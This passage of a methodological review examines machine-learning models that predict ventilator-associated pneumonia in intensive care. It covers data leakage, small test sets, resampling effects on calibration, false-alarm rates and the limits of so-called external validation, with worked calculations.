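The support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, fitted the training patients almost perfectly but came last on the test set. XGBoost also overfitted but still had the best test score, so overfitting alone is no reason to reject a model. The scores of simple models can fall as much. In *Construction and Validation of a Predictive Model*, the AUROC of a six-input logistic regression for elderly ICU patients fell from 0.859 to 0.813.

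A small drop from the training score to the test score is only weak reassurance, because an error that runs through the whole dataset raises both. In the XGBoost model of Ashrafi and colleagues, for example, length of stay caused the same leakage in both sets. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, also of brain-injured patients in MIMIC-III, had reached only 0.706. Ashrafi and colleagues credit their improvement to better selection of inputs and to SMOTE, which creates artificial cases. But 39% of their patients had VAP, so SMOTE had little imbalance to correct. Length of stay is a likelier explanation, since it ranked as their most important input, while the top inputs in the earlier study were tracheostomy, transfusion and a feeding tube.

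Ashrafi and colleagues write that longer ICU stays lowered the model's output but then interpret this as a sign of higher risk, so the direction of the effect is unclear. Retraining the model without the two length-of-stay inputs would show how much of its 0.940 performance depends on them.

In *Prediction model, risk factor score and ventilator-associated pneumonia* (2025), Meng, Shi and colleagues matched 363 patients with VAP in two Wuhan hospitals to 363 patients of the same sex and similar age without it, and used 70% of them for training. XGBoost separated the training patients completely, with an AUROC of 1.000, yet its AUROC fell by less than 0.02, to 0.983, on the remaining patients. The AUROC of a random forest fell from 0.981 to 0.975.

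One of the model's main inputs was time on the ventilator. The team counted this up to diagnosis for patients with VAP, but up to the end of ventilation for the others. A doctor treating a patient without VAP cannot know when ventilation will end. A random split cannot reveal this problem because the same counting rule applies to the training and test sets. The model's AUROC is also hard to explain from the other inputs. APACHE II, a measure of how ill a patient is, ranked first, but its median was 24 in patients with VAP and 22 in the others. A simple risk score that the team built from eight of the same variables had an AUROC of only 0.857 on the same patients.

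### What a random split cannot reveal

When a single hospital's patients are split at random into training and test sets, both sets come from the same doctors, years and record system. If billing codes miss a third of VAP cases, they miss them in both sets. The same applies if patients without VAP enter the comparison on their last day on the ventilator, as in Tarragona. If a model has learned when Boston doctors order sputum tests, that pattern will also hold for its Boston test patients. None of these faults widens the gap between the training and test scores. A random split also cannot show how the model would perform in another hospital, or in the same hospital a few years later.

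Testing on later patients covers at least the last of these. *Interpretable machine learning for early predicting the risk of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (2025) used MIMIC-IV records from 2008–2019 for 401 stroke patients, 149 of whom had VAP. The team split the 401 patients 80/20, trained ten kinds of model and then tested them on 118 patients treated in the same hospital from 2020 to 2022.

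| Method | AUROC, random split | AUROC, later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.790 | 0.554 |
| Random forest | 0.776 | 0.644 |
| LightGBM | 0.776 | 0.621 |
| XGBoost | 0.740 | 0.618 |
| Logistic regression | 0.710 | 0.587 |
| Support vector machine | 0.670 | 0.637 |

All ten models scored lower on the later patients than on the earlier ones. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as independent, fell from first place to last, and the support vector machine rose from last place to second. The later patients had VAP more often (54% compared with 37%), and their lungs took up oxygen less well. The earlier scores were probably also too high, since the paper describes choosing the seven inputs before it describes the split. The abstract nevertheless calls the random forest "reliable". The team appears to have picked that model for its score on the later patients, so even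 its 0.644 is the best of ten scores.

The simple risk score of Meng and colleagues held up better, reaching 0.879 (confidence interval 0.843 to 0.914) on 177 further pairs of patients, all from 2022. This supports the score's ability to distinguish cases from controls of this kind, although ventilation time was again one of its inputs. The team did not report testing its XGBoost model on these patients, so that model's 0.983 lacks this support.

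### Giang's two tasks

Giang and colleagues trained models for two tasks. In the first, the models made predictions at hour 48 of ventilation, using the previous 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours of data. In the second, they made predictions 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours after admission for all intensive care patients, ventilated or not. With five methods and four time windows, each task had 20 models. The table gives their test AUROCs.

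| Method | Ventilated, 6 h | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | All ICU patients, 6 h | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.799 | 0.794 | 0.775 | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.796 | 0.820 | 0.854 |
| Random forest | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.822 | 0.838 |
| Support vector machine | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| Logistic regression | 0.744 | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.788 | 0.812 | 0.822 |
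| Neural network | 0.731 | 0.740 | 0.722 | 0.741 | 0.587 | 0.712 | 0.753 | 0.820 |

The best AUROC for ventilated patients was 0.799. The abstract describes the 6,126 ventilated patients and the prediction at hour 48 of ventilation, but it gives the best AUROC as 0.854, which comes from the other task. The body of the paper reports the two tasks separately, but the abstract does not make clear that there were two. *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, a 2026 review, repeats the 0.854 and concludes that such models may help to recognise VAP earlier in "high-risk mechanically ventilated patients".

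Predicting VAP among all ICU patients is easier because many of them are never ventilated and so cannot get it. Hours on the ventilator was one of the inputs, so the model could give most of these patients a low risk from this input alone. Only 4.97% of the patients in this task had VAP. If these were the same 524 cases, the group contained about 10,500 people, roughly 4,400 more without VAP than in the first task. If the model correctly ranked 80% of pairs made up of a case and a patient without VAP from the first task, it would reach the overall AUC of 0.854 by correctly ranking 92% of the pairs with the additional patients.

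Giang and colleagues also compared their models with two older scores, CURB-65 and PIRO, which had AUROCs of about 0.50 and 0.56 on ventilated patients. Doctors use CURB-65 to judge how severe a pneumonia is, and PIRO to estimate the risk of death in patients who already have VAP. Neither is meant to predict who will get VAP, so outperforming them shows little about how well a model does so. The same applies to the CPIS, a diagnostic score that had an AUROC of 0.59 in the study by Liang and colleagues, who calculated it from early data, before patients could meet the definition of VAP. Logistic regression is a fairer comparison, and with 48 hours of data on ventilated patients its AUROC came within 0.015 of XGBoost's.

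### How much of a score is luck

Another random split would put other patients in the test set and give a different AUROC. For a test set with m cases and n patients without VAP, a standard approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of A is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Giang's test set for ventilated patients had about 105 cases and 1,120 others. With A = 0.80, the standard error is 0.026, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.85. The paper gives no intervals. Cross-validation that tested all 524 cases would have roughly halved the uncertainty, to about ±0.02.

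When two methods are tested on the same patients, chance affects their scores in similar ways, so the difference between the scores is more certain than either score. If the chance errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.03. XGBoost's lead over logistic regression with six hours of data (0.055) would then probably be real, while its lead over the random forest (0.028) could be due to chance. XGBoost came first in three of the four windows, but all four comparisons used the same test patients, so this is weaker evidence than three wins in separate groups of patients would be.

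Some of the paper's reasoning relies on differences too small to interpret. Giang and colleagues note that XGBoost did worse with longer windows and suggest that older measurements lose their relevance. However, the four scores lie within 0.024 of each other and do not fall steadily. The team also points out that the random forest did slightly better with longer windows.

Choosing the best of many models on the test set adds a further bias, because the highest score is likely to be partly due to chance. If 20 models were equally accurate and their errors had the same correlation of 0.8, the best of them would, on average, score about 0.02 above its true value. Giang and colleagues chose the best combination of method and window for each task and built their reduced models from it. The five-input model for ventilated patients had a specificity of 69% at a sensitivity of 80%, and the nine-input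 model for all ICU patients had 73%. They could have avoided the bias by using cross-validation scores to choose the combination and testing only that one.

Some published intervals are implausibly narrow. Ashrafi and colleagues report 0.935 to 0.954 for their XGBoost model, but with about 98 cases in a test set of 251, the approximation gives 0.91 to 0.97, more than three times as wide. Their interval may describe how much the score varied between repeated runs on the same patients, not how much it would vary between samples of patients. They also chose XGBoost from six methods by its score on the test set, although the random forest's score of 0.925 was well within the margin of error.

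*Risk Factor Assessment and Predictive Modeling for Ventilator‐Associated Pneumonia* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has an even smaller test set, of 64 patients. The team studied 213 ventilated patients in Beijing, 73 of whom had VAP. They combined CT scans, ventilator readings and clinical data in a neural network, and XGBoost helped choose the clinical inputs. The AUROC was 0.91 on the 149 training patients and 0.86 on the test set. The published interval for the test AUROC is 0.80 to 0.91, but it should be closer to 0.75 to 0.97 if about a third of the test patients had VAP, as in the whole group.

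The sensitivity of 76.2% and specificity of 80.4% that the paper reports for the 64 patients are also puzzling, because no division of 64 patients into cases and non-cases produces both figures. For example, detecting 16 of 21 cases would give the reported sensitivity, but no whole number of correct results among the other 43 patients would give the reported specificity. The figures may be averages over repeated samples.

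Zhang and colleagues then ran the model on 43 new patients and report an "alert accuracy" of 87.5%, meaning that it flagged 28 of the 32 patients with VAP. This is a sensitivity, and the paper does not report how many of the 11 patients without VAP were also flagged. Almost three quarters of the 43 patients had VAP, far more than in any ordinary unit.

### How the test set gets contaminated

Test patients can influence a model before training starts, often during data preparation steps such as selecting inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested 32 candidate variables for a link with VAP in all 213 patients, including the 64 who later formed the test set. If none of the 32 were related to VAP, each would have a true AUROC of 0.5, but the best would reach about 0.60 by chance in a group of this size. It would also score about 0.60 on the test patients, because their data had helped to select it,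 but 0.5 on new patients.

The bias in this study is probably smaller than that, because the team corrected for the number of variables it tried and some differences were large. For example, 56% of patients with VAP had a sizeable area of solid-looking lung on CT, compared with 23% of the others. Ashrafi and colleagues also chose their 15 inputs before splitting the data. They then tried removing each one, apparently judging the result by the test AUROC, but this did no harm because they kept all 15.

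SMOTE causes more serious trouble when a team applies it too early. It creates an artificial case by picking a real case a, finding a similar case b and choosing a random point between them:

new case = a + u(b − a)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a team has 100 patients with VAP and 900 without. It creates 800 artificial cases to balance the groups and only then holds back 20%. The test set will contain about 180 "cases", of which 160 are artificial. For 96% of those, at least one of the two real patients behind them is in the training set, so the model has already seen something very similar. Half of the test set now has VAP, which also raises the AUPRC expected from guessing from 0.10 to 0.50. Ashrafi and colleagues avoided this by applying SMOTE only to the training parts within cross-validation.

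### PREDICT and its near-perfect scores

Data from the same patient can also end up in both the training and test sets. This may explain the highest scores in the VAP literature, which Agard and colleagues reported for PREDICT, a neural network that processes five vital signs hour by hour. They matched 452 VAP episodes in MIMIC-IV with 452 ventilation episodes from other patients and predicted whether VAP would begin within the next 6, 12 or 24 hours.

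| VAP within | AUPRC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.960 | 89.7% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| 12 hours | 0.941 | 85.9% | 99.6% | 85.6% |
| 24 hours | 0.947 | 85.1% | 99.2% | 85.0% |

The team cut each recording into 24-hour windows starting one hour apart, so neighbouring windows share 23 hours. It used 60% of the data for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The paper reports that the share of windows followed by VAP was the same in all three sets, but does not mention keeping each patient's windows together. If the team assigned the windows one by one, each test window had an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of having at least one of its immediate neighbours in the training set. A network could then classify a test window correctly by memorising overlapping recordings and their labels from the training set.

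The results fit this explanation. Pneumonia is usually harder to predict further ahead, and in Tarragona the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.75 over two days. PREDICT's AUPRC hardly changed between 6 and 24 hours, as expected if the network were recognising recordings. XGBoost had an AUPRC of 0.941 at 6 hours, but Agard and colleagues call the conventional methods "completely worthless" at 24. They attribute the difference to the network's ability to follow trends over time. That is possible, but five vital signs would then have to be enough to predict pneumonia almost perfectly a day ahead, which no other VAP study has found. They also compare their result with AUROCs of 0.84 for Liang's model and 0.76 for an XGBoost model by Samadani and colleagues, but neither study used PREDICT's test examples.

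The paper lists SMOTE among the preparation steps before the split, which raises the question of whether artificial cases reached the test set. The published figures allow a partial check. The team set the alarm threshold so that sensitivity equalled PPV, which means that false alarms and missed cases were equally numerous. If π is the share of test windows followed by VAP, then

π / (1 − π) = (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)

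For the 6-hour model, π is 0.003 / 0.103, or about 3%. It is about 3% for the 12-hour model and 5% for the 24-hour model. It would be 50% in a fully balanced test set, so the team cannot have tested on one.

The paper also says that fewer than 1% of windows were positive before SMOTE, which is below the 3% to 5% range. That figure may refer to all ventilated patients, whereas half of the matched episodes had VAP. An episode of the median length of 8.4 days gives about 180 windows, so between 2% and 7% of the matched windows should be positive, depending on how far ahead the model predicts. Artificial cases are therefore not needed to explain the 3% to 5%.

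The Brier scores also do not fit the other results. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Agard and colleagues report scores of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10 for the three models and describe the calibration as good. If 3% of windows were positive, predicting a 3% risk for every window would give a score of 0.03, which is better than the 6-hour model's. Either PREDICT's predicted risks were much too high for most windows, or the team calculated the Brier scores on different data.

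The journal published the reviewers' reports. One reviewer asked whether early signs of VAP in the observation window meant that the model was "just detecting the present". Agard and colleagues conceded that some windows lay very close to onset and added this to their limitations. The other reviewer asked why the AUROC stayed at 1 for all three models. The team answered that rounding had hidden values of 0.997 to 0.999, which does not explain why the values were so high. The team also said it had used SMOTE "during training", which agrees with the calculation above. Neither reviewer asked whether windows from one patient could be in both the training and the test set.

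The team could resolve this by repeating the analysis with all of each patient's data in either the training set or the test set. Other researchers could do the same, since MIMIC-IV is open to them and the team offers its code on request. Until somebody does this, the PREDICT scores are not good evidence that vital signs can predict VAP.

### The models compared

The table lists models tested on patients from the hospitals that supplied their training data. Intervals marked "about" come from the approximation above, not from the papers. The models cannot be ranked by AUROC because their tasks, labels and comparison patients differ.

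| Model | Task | Cases / patients | Data and split | Test AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giang, XGBoost | At hour 48 of ventilation | 524 / 6,126 | MIMIC-III, 80/20 | 0.799 | None given; about ±0.05 |
| Giang, XGBoost | 48 hours after admission, all ICU patients | 4.97% of patients | MIMIC-III, 80/20 | 0.854 | None given |
| Faucher, explainable boosting machine | 48 hours after intubation | 470 / 19,141 | MIMIC-III, 80/20 | 0.915 | About ±0.04 |
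| Liang, random forest | 24 hours after intubation | 212 / 10,431 | MIMIC-III, five-fold cross-validation | 0.84 | Standard deviation only; about ±0.03 |
| Ashrafi, XGBoost | VAP at any point, brain injury | 328 / 836 | MIMIC-III, 70/30 | 0.940 | 0.935–0.954; about ±0.03 |
| Zappalà, XGBoost ensemble | Updated during ventilation | 595 / 3,523 stays | MIMIC-III | 0.71 | About ±0.02 at best |
| Tarragona, XGBoost | "24 hours" before diagnosis or end of ventilation | 314 / 2,714 | One Spanish ICU, 80/20 | 0.90 | About ±0.05 |
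| Meng, XGBoost | Cases against matched controls | 363 / 726 | Two Wuhan hospitals, 70/30 | 0.983 | None given; about ±0.02 |
| Meng, eight-variable score | Cases against matched controls | 177 / 354 | Further patients, same hospitals | 0.879 | 0.843–0.914 |
| Agard, neural network | VAP within 6, 12 or 24 hours | 452 / 904 episodes | MIMIC-IV, 60/20/20, apparently by window | 0.997–0.999 | In the supplement |
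| Zhang, neural network with XGBoost | During ventilation | 73 / 213 | One Beijing hospital, 70/30 | 0.86 | 0.80–0.91; about ±0.11 |
| *Interpretable machine learning*, random forest | 24 hours after ventilation began, stroke | 149 / 401 | MIMIC-IV, 80/20 | 0.776 | About ±0.11 |
| *Interpretable machine learning*, random forest | 24 hours after ventilation began, stroke | 64 / 118 | Later patients, same hospital | 0.644 | About ±0.10 |

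## Predicted risks, alarm thresholds and false alarms

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common VAP is and on the threshold that triggers the alarm, so a model with an AUROC of 0.90 can still produce mostly false alarms.

### How often an alarm is right

Berrueta and colleagues published the counts behind their 24-hour Tarragona model, which make it possible to work this out.

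| | VAP | No VAP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 52 | 73 | 125 |
| No alarm | 11 | 407 | 418 |
| Total | 63 | 480 | 543 |

The sensitivity is 52/63, or 82.5%, and the specificity is 407/480, or 84.8%. The PPV is 52/125, or 42%.

That figure applies to one prediction per patient, with VAP in 11.6% of them, but a live tool repeats its prediction throughout the stay. Suppose the model scores every patient once a day, and an alarm counts as correct if VAP begins within a day. At the Boston rate of 23.8 cases per 1,000 ventilator-days, reported by Zappalà and colleagues, 1,000 daily scores would give

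correct alarms = 23.8 × 0.825 = 19.6

false alarms = 976.2 × 0.152 = 148.5

PPV = 19.6 / (19.6 + 148.5) = 11.7%

That is more than seven false alarms for each correct one. The result depends heavily on the VAP rate, as the same calculation for two European rates shows.

| VAP cases per 1,000 ventilator-days | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 (Italian registry) | 8.7 | 150.5 | 5% |
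| 18.6 (Jackson and colleagues, 11 countries) | 15.4 | 149.3 | 9% |
| 23.8 (Boston) | 19.6 | 148.5 | 12% |

The PPV of 12% assumes a VAP rate taken from another hospital, which used a different label. Tarragona's own rate was probably lower. Its 2,714 patients spent a median of 7.9 days on the ventilator. If the mean were the same, the rate would be about 15 cases per 1,000 ventilator days, and the PPV would be about 8%. The mean was probably longer, because a few very long stays usually raise it above the median, and a longer mean would make the rate lower still. The 12% also assumes that the sensitivity and specificity hold on ordinary days of ventilation. The specificity may well be lower on those days, because the test set assessed patients without VAP on their last day of ventilation, when many of them were recovering.

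Counting an alarm two days before VAP as false is too strict, because staff might welcome the extra day. If alarms up to two days ahead counted as correct, and the model were as sensitive two days ahead as one day ahead, the PPV would rise to about 21%.

Other models would also produce mostly false alarms. Frondelius, Atkova and colleagues (2024) pooled results from ten VAP models and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 90%, which would give a PPV of 15% at the Boston rate. For half of its alarms to be correct at that rate, the Tarragona model would need a specificity of about 98% with its sensitivity unchanged.

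Published PPVs can be much higher than this because of how researchers assemble their test sets. Agard and colleagues quote a PPV of 68.5% for the XGBoost model by Samadani and colleagues, with a sensitivity of about 68% and a specificity of 67%. Those three figures are consistent only if about half of the test examples were VAP cases. In the full database, 9,204 of 57,944 patients (16%) had a suspected VAP event, and the PPV at that prevalence would be 28% with the same sensitivity and specificity. With one score a day at the Boston rate, it would be about 5%.

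### Reading a calibration plot

Many tools also display the predicted risk, so their calibration matters. To draw a calibration plot, researchers group the test patients by predicted risk, then plot each group's average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share who developed VAP on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. The model overestimates the risk for groups that fall below it.

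Two numbers summarise the plot. They come from fitting a line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of VAP = a + b × (log-odds of the predicted risk)

The slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, a common result of overfitting. Researchers usually estimate the intercept a with the slope fixed at 1, so that it measures whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means overestimation. An intercept of −0.69, for example, means the true odds are half the predicted odds. The table shows both kinds of error in invented data.

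| Predicted risk | Observed, if the intercept is −0.69 and the slope is 1 | Observed, if the slope is 0.5 and the model is right at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| 40% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| 60% | 42.9% | 29.0% |

In the middle column, every point lies below the diagonal. In the right-hand column, the points cross it because the model underestimates low risks and overestimates high ones.

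The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to rank patients. It needs a benchmark, because rare outcomes produce low scores automatically. If a share π of patients have VAP, predicting π for everyone gives a score of π(1 − π), which is 0.10 for the Tarragona test set.

A poorly calibrated model can also have a low Brier score. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained published models on ten clinical datasets. One of the models, a random forest for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, had a Brier score of 0.016. Only 1.85% of the measurements were low, so predicting the same risk every time would have scored 0.018. The model's calibration slope was 0.11, which means that its predicted risks were far too spread out.

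### What the VAP studies report

Few VAP studies give these numbers. Berrueta and colleagues report accuracy, sensitivity, AUROC and the counts above but not calibration, although their dashboard shows doctors each patient's predicted risk. Agard and colleagues published calibration plots and Brier scores for PREDICT only because a peer reviewer pointed out that a model could give an 80% risk when the real risk was 20%. Those Brier scores do not fit the rest of their results, as the previous section showed.

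*Interpretable machine learning for early predicting the risk of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, the study of stroke patients, shows a calibration curve for its final model but gives no slope, intercept or Brier score in the text. Its web tool nevertheless displays risks to two decimal places, such as 68.51%.

Two studies of nomograms (paper scoring charts based on logistic regression) checked calibration with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed numbers of cases across groups of patients. *Construction and Validation of a Risk Prediction Model for Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia*, a study of children, concludes that calibration was good, with p-values of 0.970 for the patients used to build the model and 0.524 for the validation group. *Development and validation of a prognostic nomogram for predicting ventilator-associated pneumonia risk* reaches the same conclusion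 for elderly stroke patients.

Neither result is very reassuring. An ordinary logistic regression is almost automatically well calibrated on the patients used to fit it, and a high p-value in a small validation group may only mean that the test had too few patients to detect poor calibration. The AUROC also fell between the fitting and validation groups, by about 0.11 in the children's study and 0.12 in the stroke study. A fall of that size usually comes with a calibration slope well below 1, but neither study appears to have calculated the slope.

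Precise calibration estimates need many cases. If the Tarragona team divided its 543 test patients into ten groups, each would contain about 54. A group with eight VAP cases would have an observed risk of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 27%.

The closest figure to a calibration slope for daily VAP predictions is the mean slope of 0.58 in *Early detection of ICU acquired infections*, which covers all infections acquired in intensive care. If the average prediction was right, a patient predicted to have four times the average risk actually had a little over twice the average. *Machine learning optimization of obstructive sleep apnea screening* reports a slope of 0.97 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.01), an intercept of −0.02 and a Brier score for its XGBoost model, and VAP studies could report the same measures.

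### What thinning the training data does to the risks

The Tarragona models almost certainly overestimate risk because of how the team balanced its training data. The training set contained 251 patients with VAP and 1,920 without. For the 24-hour model, the team kept 1.3 patients without VAP for each patient with it, about 326, and discarded the other 83%.

Suppose a group of similar patients in the thinned data contains 50 cases and 50 non-cases. The model learns a risk of 50%. But those 50 non-cases stand for about 294 in the original data, so the real risk is 50/344, or 14.5%.

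The general correction is

corrected risk = βp / (βp + 1 − p), where β = [π / (1 − π)] / [t / (1 − t)]

Here p is the displayed risk, π is the actual share of patients with VAP, and t is their share in the thinned training data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) gives an equivalent formula. For the 24-hour model, π is 0.116 and t is 1/2.3, so β, the share of non-cases that the team kept, is 0.17.

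The team used different ratios for its other two models, 0.8 non-cases per case at 48 hours and 0.9 at 72 hours, so the same number on the dashboard means something different for each model.

| Displayed risk | Corrected, 24-hour model | Corrected, 48-hour model | Corrected, 72-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| 80% | 40% | 30% | 32% |

The paper does not mention correcting the displayed risks. The table sets π to the share of patients who ever had VAP, but for a daily score at the Boston rate, π would be 0.024 and a displayed 50% would correspond to a risk of about 3%. A hospital with a different VAP rate would need its own value of π.

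Andersen and colleagues show how large this error can be in practice. One of their datasets came from a gradient-boosting model that predicts daily whether an ICU patient will die within 48 hours. The patient died within that time on 4.6% of the 61,203 patient-days.

| Training data | AUROC | Brier score | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.89 | 0.034 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Cases duplicated until the groups were equal | 0.88 | 0.037 | −0.91 | 0.66 |
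| Non-cases discarded until the groups were equal | 0.88 | 0.155 | −3.16 | 0.91 |

The three models have almost the same AUROC, but the model trained on thinned data has a Brier score more than three times the 0.044 that a constant prediction of 4.6% would get. Its intercept means that the predicted odds were about 24 times too high. According to the formula, thinning alone would make them 21 times too high, so applying the formula would remove nearly all of the error.

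The formula does not work for SMOTE. When Liu applied it to boosted models trained with SMOTE's artificial cases, the average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Randomly removing non-cases changes how many there are but not what they look like. Liu suggests that SMOTE also changes what the cases look like, because it invents new ones, but the study did not test this directly.

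A more general repair is to fit a new curve from predicted to observed risk on held-back patients, which cut the gap to 0.026. However, this leaves fewer patients to train the model. Liu set aside 30% of the training patients, which in Tarragona would mean about 75 of the 251 cases. Recalibration also might not work. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which it could not always undo the damage.

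The simplest solution is to train on all the patients. XGBoost can easily handle 2,171, and thinning the data by discarding most of them seldom improves the ranking. Thinning clearly raised the AUROC in only one of Andersen and colleagues' ten datasets, from 0.88 to 0.91 for low blood sugar. Teams usually balance their data because a model trained on data with few cases seldom predicts a risk above 50%, so an alarm set at 50% would hardly ever sound. Lowering the threshold solves that problem directly. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found that, for logistic regression, balancing the data improved the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity no more than moving the threshold did.

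### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

A threshold implies a judgement about how many false alarms one correct alarm is worth. If staff should respond at a risk of 20% or more, then at exactly 20% the response helps one patient and is wasted on four, and the two balance. Each false alarm therefore costs a quarter as much as a correct one gains. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put both on one scale:

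net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false ones, n the number of patients, and pₜ the threshold risk. For the Tarragona test set at a threshold of 20%, the three possible policies give

- follow the model: 52/543 − (73/543) × 0.25 = 0.062
- respond for everyone: 63/543 − (480/543) × 0.25 = −0.105
- respond for no one: 0

Responding to the model's alarms provides the same net benefit as 6.2 correct alarms per 100 patients with no false alarms. Responding as if the alarm had sounded for every patient does more harm than good.

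A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Drawing a full curve requires every patient's predicted risk, because the alarms must be counted again at each threshold. Berrueta and colleagues published the counts for only one alarm setting, apparently a displayed risk of 50%, so the calculation above and the table below apply different exchange rates to the same 125 alarms.

| Threshold risk | False alarms worth one correct alarm | Follow the model | Respond for everyone |
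|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.081 | 0.018 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.062 | −0.105 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.006 | −0.473 |

Intervening only when there is an alarm is better than intervening for every patient or for none at any risk threshold between 2.6% and 42%. The lower limit is the VAP rate among patients without an alarm, and the upper limit is the PPV.

When the model runs every day, the PPV at the Boston rate is at most 12%, and net benefit at a threshold of 20% falls to −0.018 per patient-day. A unit using this threshold would do better with no alarm. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms and might make net benefit positive again, but the published counts are not enough to calculate by how much.

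### A cheap response and a costly one

The right threshold depends on what staff do when the alarm sounds. Raising the head of the bed takes almost no effort, so a unit might accept 50 unnecessary responses for each useful one, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2%. In the Tarragona test set, responding for everyone is the best policy at any threshold below 2.6%, so for this measure staff do not need a model and should raise the head of every bed. In their reply to the reviewers, Agard and colleagues cite an analysis of Boston patients in MIMIC-IV, in which 89% had the head of the bed raised but only 0.3% received every measure in the recommended set. An alarm might do more good if it prompted the measures that staff often left out.

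At the other extreme, doctors might accept only two unnecessary courses of antibiotics for each useful one, a threshold of 33%. On the 24-hour Tarragona model, a real risk of 33% corresponds to a displayed risk of about 75%. Some alarms would therefore not justify antibiotics, since a patient who only just sets off the alarm, at a displayed risk of 50%, has a real risk of about 15%. The test-set PPV of 42% is above the threshold because it is an average over all flagged patients, including those at higher risk.

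Sending a sample to the laboratory lies in between. At a threshold of 10%, the daily alarm would have a net benefit of 0.003 at the Boston rate, barely better than no alarm. One of PREDICT's reviewers warned that frequent alerts could lead doctors to prescribe more antibiotics. Agard and colleagues agreed, and wrote that a high predicted risk should prompt doctors to reassess the patient and perhaps take a sample, not to prescribe antibiotics directly.

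The exchange rates of 50, nine and two are illustrations, and clinicians may prefer others. But the published thresholds were not based on any such judgement. The stroke study that used machine learning chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. For a well-calibrated model, that rule flags everyone whose risk is above the dataset's average, however burdensome the response is. Agard and colleagues chose the threshold at which sensitivity equals PPV. The stroke nomogram's threshold was 66% for the patients used to build it and 44% for the validation patients, so its validation result does not show how an alarm fixed in advance would have performed.

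### Repeated alarms

In a unit with 20 ventilated patients, the daily Tarragona alarm would sound about three and a half times a day at the Boston rate, with a correct alarm roughly once every two and a half days. Staff who get many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. ICU staff already deal with alarms from monitors, pumps and ventilators, and a VAP tool would add to these. Neither Berrueta and colleagues nor Agard and colleagues measured how staff respond to their models. The Tarragona dashboard may interrupt people less than an audible alarm, but it helps only if someone looks at it and the displayed risks are right.

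Counting every daily alarm separately may exaggerate the burden. A patient with badly injured lungs may exceed the threshold every day for a week, and the software could group those alarms into one or suppress further alarms for two or three days after staff have responded. This helps more when the false alarms recur in the same patients. Suppose 884 of 1,000 patients never get VAP, as in Tarragona, and each of them is scored on six days with a 15.2% chance of a false alarm each time. Then 134 patients would have a false alarm if the alarms always occurred in the same people, compared with 555 if they occurred at random. With one grouped alarm per patient, and 96 of the 116 VAP cases flagged, the PPV would be 42% in the first case and 15% in the second.

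Silencing may also suppress a true alarm, for example if a patient has a false alarm on Wednesday and begins to develop pneumonia on Friday. The software could sound again when the predicted risk rises well above its level at the first alarm, but that rule needs testing too. The Tarragona team could use its records to count how many separate alarms each rule would have produced per 100 ventilator-days and how many VAP cases would have had their alarms silenced.

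## How the models perform in other hospitals

A model and alarm threshold that work in one unit may fail in another. Moving a model to another hospital can change how well it ranks patients and how accurate its predicted risks are. External validation measures both changes by testing the unchanged model on patients from other hospitals. Few teams have done this for VAP, and some studies call their validation "external" even though the patients came from the hospital that supplied the training data.

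### Later patients, held-out hospitals and independent hospitals

| Test patients | What usually stays the same | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients in the training hospital | Record system, laboratory, most staff and routines | Changes over time in patients, treatment and recording |
| Patients in hospitals of the same network that the team left out of training | Database format and labelling rule | Dependence on the habits of the training hospitals |
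| Patients in independent hospitals | Only the model | Differences in record systems, measurement units, national practice and diagnosis as well |

The stroke study *Interpretable machine learning for early predicting the risk of ventilator-associated pneumonia* describes its 2020–2022 patients as an external test cohort, although they came from the same Boston hospital as the training patients. Wei, Cao and colleagues also used a later release of MIMIC-IV for "external testing" of their model, which predicts death in patients with VAP (*An interpretable machine learning model for predicting in-hospital mortality in ICU patients*). A newer release contains the older patients too, so researchers have to separate the years themselves. The stroke study's abstract gives a total of 419 patients, but its two groups of 401 and 118 add up to 519. This is probably a typing error; otherwise, 100 patients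 were in both groups.

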